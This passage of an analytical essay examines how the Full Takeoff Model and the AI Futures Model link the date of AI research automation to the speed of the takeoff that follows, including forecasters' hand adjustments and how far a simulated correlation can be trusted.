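A second change assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson's median. This change alone moves the predicted date of full automation to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The 2.5% figure is hard to support with data, but estimates of 1% or 10% also give dates well before 2040.

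The interval also shortened. In the model, investment surges once AI can automate 6% of tasks. The time from that surge to full automation fell from about four years with the original inputs to two to three years with the new ones. In the joint simulation, the evidence about speed and difficulty changed both T1 and the interval. Someone using a chained forecast could easily have moved T1 forward and kept the old interval.

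### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model also measures progress in effective compute, but it focuses on research inside the leading AI company. Its three stages all use the same equations.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The original version of the model extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Each forecaster guessed what time horizon an AC would need, and the model converted this into a requirement for effective compute. As AI approaches that requirement, it automates more of the company's coding, which speeds up experiments.

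The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The main factor is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage is short if an AC already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, or if faster coding helps research a lot despite limited computing power for experiments.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches ASI and eventually the limits of intelligence. In some runs, AI gets from the SAR to ASI in months. In others, the self-improvement stalls, and ASI comes only once more computing power is available.

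The difference depends largely on two numbers. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of effective compute a company gets from each unit of actual computing power. The model assumes that

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort,

where β describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Suppose that rate and the company's computing power stay fixed, so that only taste improves. If each doubling of S brings m doublings of taste, taste is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where

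b = 2^(β/m − 1).

With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so b was about 1.2, meaning each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. AI 2027's takeoff forecast corresponds to a b of about 0.7, which requires m to be about twice β.

### Early runs have stronger feedback loops

Lifland's inputs are uncertain, so b varies from run to run. It was below 1 in 38% of runs, and in those runs better taste alone would make progress accelerate. The feedback loop was at least as strong as AI 2027's median in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrived in 2027.

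By Bayes' theorem, a run with a loop this strong was also about twice as likely as the average run to reach an SC in 2027 (35/17 ≈ 2.1). In the model, early arrival is therefore evidence of a fast takeoff, but it isn't conclusive because 65% of the 2027 runs had a weaker loop.

The model's developers give two reasons for the link. First, some inputs affect progress both before and after the SC. For instance, if improvements get harder to find only slowly, automated coding brings larger gains before the SC and better research taste brings larger gains afterwards. Second, the developers correlated the inputs for how fast AI improves at coding with those for how fast its research taste improves, so a run with rapid progress in coding tends to have rapid progress in taste.

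The first reason follows from the equations, while the second is a direct judgement about dependence, like choosing a copula. The judgement is plausible, because better training methods could improve both skills, but the model can't be evidence for a correlation that its developers put in. Setting those correlations to zero and repeating the comparison would show how much of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from the equations.

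The 17% and 35% figures also leave out part of the link between T1 and D, because b assumes fixed computing power. In the full model, the supply of computing power grows more slowly in later years, so a later takeoff takes longer. One of the developers tested this by delaying the AC in two ways. Making the time-horizon trend less steep in later years moved the AC to January 2040 and ASI to March 2044. Raising the current doubling time of the time horizon to 9.5 months moved them to December 2039 and February 2044. The interval was about 4.2 years in both tests, compared with 2.7 years when the AC came much earlier. In these tests, the date of the AC mattered more for D than the reason for the delay. The developer noted that the settings can also affect takeoff by changing how gradually AI automates coding.

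### Adjusting the results by hand

None of the forecasters accepts the model's output unchanged. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also forecast a faster takeoff, raising the chance of getting from the AC to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's help with chip design and manufacturing and with the wider economy, which could bring ASI within three years even if better software isn't enough.

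These probabilities don't say which runs become faster, and the link with T1 depends on that. Suppose takeoff lasts less than three years in 60% of early runs and 26% of late ones, and half the runs are early, so that the average is Lifland's original 43%. He could reach 60% in at least two ways:

| | Early runs under 3 years | Late runs under 3 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the adjustment | 60% | 26% | 34 points |
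| 30% of the slow runs become fast, whatever their date | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| Same chance for every arrival date | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The first way fits his reasoning better, because help from chip factories matters most in runs that would otherwise be slow. It weakens the dependence, while the second way removes it. If factories and robots would be more advanced by the time of a late AC, the late runs should speed up even more, and the difference could change sign.

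His adjustment to the AC raises a related problem. A data shortage that delays the AC might continue afterwards and slow takeoff. Moving the distribution of T1 later and the distribution of D earlier, as two separate steps, does not account for that possibility.

Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates for the AC back by a year and drew his own distribution for takeoff by eye, with more probability on fast takeoffs. He also doubted that early arrival goes with a fast takeoff, so his figures may not keep the model's correlation between the two.

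The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), mostly changed the inputs. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the revision was close to the one-for-one shift that Tadepalli recommends, though medians alone are weak evidence about D.

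### What changed in August 2026

The AI Futures Project changed both halves of the model in August. To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, it added two methods to the one based on time horizon. One uses how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a guess about the company's revenue when the AC arrives implies a level of capability. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results. The three dates were similar, which made the group somewhat more confident about T1. Their agreement provides little information about D, because the methods only determine when takeoff starts.

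The model also now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, since a company has to retrain a system before it benefits from most new algorithms. This affects D directly by making very fast takeoffs less likely. If those were concentrated among early arrivals, as the December figures suggest, the change also weakened the link in the early tail.

Halstead's adjustments were more systematic than the earlier ones because he applied them to individual runs. He changed his interval between the AC and TED-AI in three steps.

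First, he capped the length of takeoff, because AI's help with making chips should rule out most very long takeoffs. For each run, he drew a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. If M is the maximum and he draws it without regard to T1, then for any length d

P(capped D > d, given T1) = P(M > d) × P(D > d, given T1).

The cap therefore has no effect on the chance that takeoff lasts more than a year. It multiplies the chance of a takeoff longer than three years by three quarters, longer than seven years by a half, and longer than ten years by a quarter. These factors are the same for every arrival date. If 20% of early runs and 60% of late ones had takeoffs longer than seven years, the cap would reduce these figures to 10% and 30%. Late runs would still be three times as likely to have a takeoff that long, but the difference would fall from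 40 percentage points to 20.

The cap can shorten the average interval considerably. If D were always 1 year for early arrivals and 8 years for late ones, the cap would leave the 1-year interval unchanged and cut the 8-year interval to an average of 5.75 years. The difference between early and late runs would fall by about a third, and the covariance would fall with it.

Second, Halstead set a minimum of six months in a randomly chosen 25% of runs, to allow for bottlenecks that the model leaves out. Real research has more steps than the equations include, and some have to happen one after another. The minimum reduces the chance of a takeoff under six months by a quarter, whatever the arrival date. It affects runs with early arrival dates most if they contain most of the very short takeoffs. Like the cap, it weakens the link without changing its direction.

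Third, he reweighted the runs to match his own distribution for the AC, which leaves D unchanged for any given arrival date. He cut the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, so each run with an AC before then counts as about 0.86 of a run, while each run with an AC after January 2035 counts almost double. The average interval gets longer because runs with a late AC tend to have longer takeoffs.

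The reweighting assumes that Halstead's additional late arrivals resemble the model's late runs. This is doubtful because one of his concerns was a bottleneck from poor judgement or misalignment in AI systems, and the model doesn't include that bottleneck. A company that got an AC only after solving these problems might then move quickly, while one that worked around them might get stuck again during takeoff. The model's late runs are late for other reasons, so they provide no evidence about which is more likely.

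Halstead's method works run by run, so it gives a complete set of pairs for T1 and D, and anyone with the runs can check the remaining correlation. Lifland's published probabilities and Kokotajlo's hand-drawn curve give only the distribution of D. To get T2 from those, a reader has to go back to the runs and decide which ones to change.

### How far to trust a modelled correlation

The main objection to these models is that a correlation from a simulation is only as reliable as the simulation's structure. Thousands of runs make the result precise, but they can't correct for a mechanism that the modeller left out.

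The Full Takeoff Model's code calculates the requirements for every level of automation from only two inputs: the FLOP needed for 100% of tasks and the gap between 20% and 100%. A forecaster might decide that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more FLOP than expected, but leave the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this means raising the full requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The formula then cuts the requirement for 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, so AI reaches the 6% level, and investment surges, about two and a half years sooner.

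In this case, the news about the hardest tasks lengthens takeoff and also makes the 20% milestone arrive earlier, which lowers the correlation between T1 and D. The milestone moves, even though the news wasn't about easy tasks, because of the shape of the curve that the model uses to fill in the levels between its inputs. If the code instead keeps the requirements for easy tasks fixed, the milestone doesn't move, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. Both curves are defensible guesses, but they imply different relationships between T1 and D.

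Davidson acknowledged other gaps of this kind. The simulation assumes continuous progress, but in the *Takeoff speeds report* he put the chance of a large, sudden jump in AI progress around the level of AGI at about 6%. A jump could make takeoff very short whether the start was early or late, so including it would probably weaken the correlation. He also pointed out that automating one task can make neighbouring tasks easier to automate, and he expected a model with this effect to produce fewer very fast and very slow takeoffs.

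Kokotajlo considered the AI Futures Model the best available model of AI research automation, but in December 2025 he did not trust it very much for timelines and trusted it even less for takeoff speeds. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about input values. The model's developers describe many of the inputs as intuitive guesses and the step from research ability to general ability as very rough. That step affects D far more than T1, because the AC is defined by coding alone.

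The model's history supports this caution. The model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems until August 2026, and adding it slowed the simulated takeoff even though there was no new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project warned that it might have overlooked other factors like this. In November, the group inferred a speed-up at Anthropic that had been very unlikely under its August forecasts. One surprise can't show whether the inputs or the equations were wrong, but it suggests that the runs covered too narrow a range of possibilities.

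Both models produce a positive link overall, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both measure progress in effective compute, let AI speed up its own development and assume that research gets harder over time. Neither was built to test Kokotajlo's argument for a fast takeoff after a late start.

A joint simulation can still be more informative than a correlation chosen by intuition, because forecasters can change its assumptions one at a time. Someone who doubts the link between the two dates can remove the correlations between inputs, let computing power grow at a constant rate, or change the curve that relates computing power to automation, and then see how much the chance of an early T2 changes. If it stays about the same, the forecast doesn't depend much on those assumptions, but if changing one of them makes it fall sharply, the forecaster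 needs evidence for that assumption before relying on the correlation.
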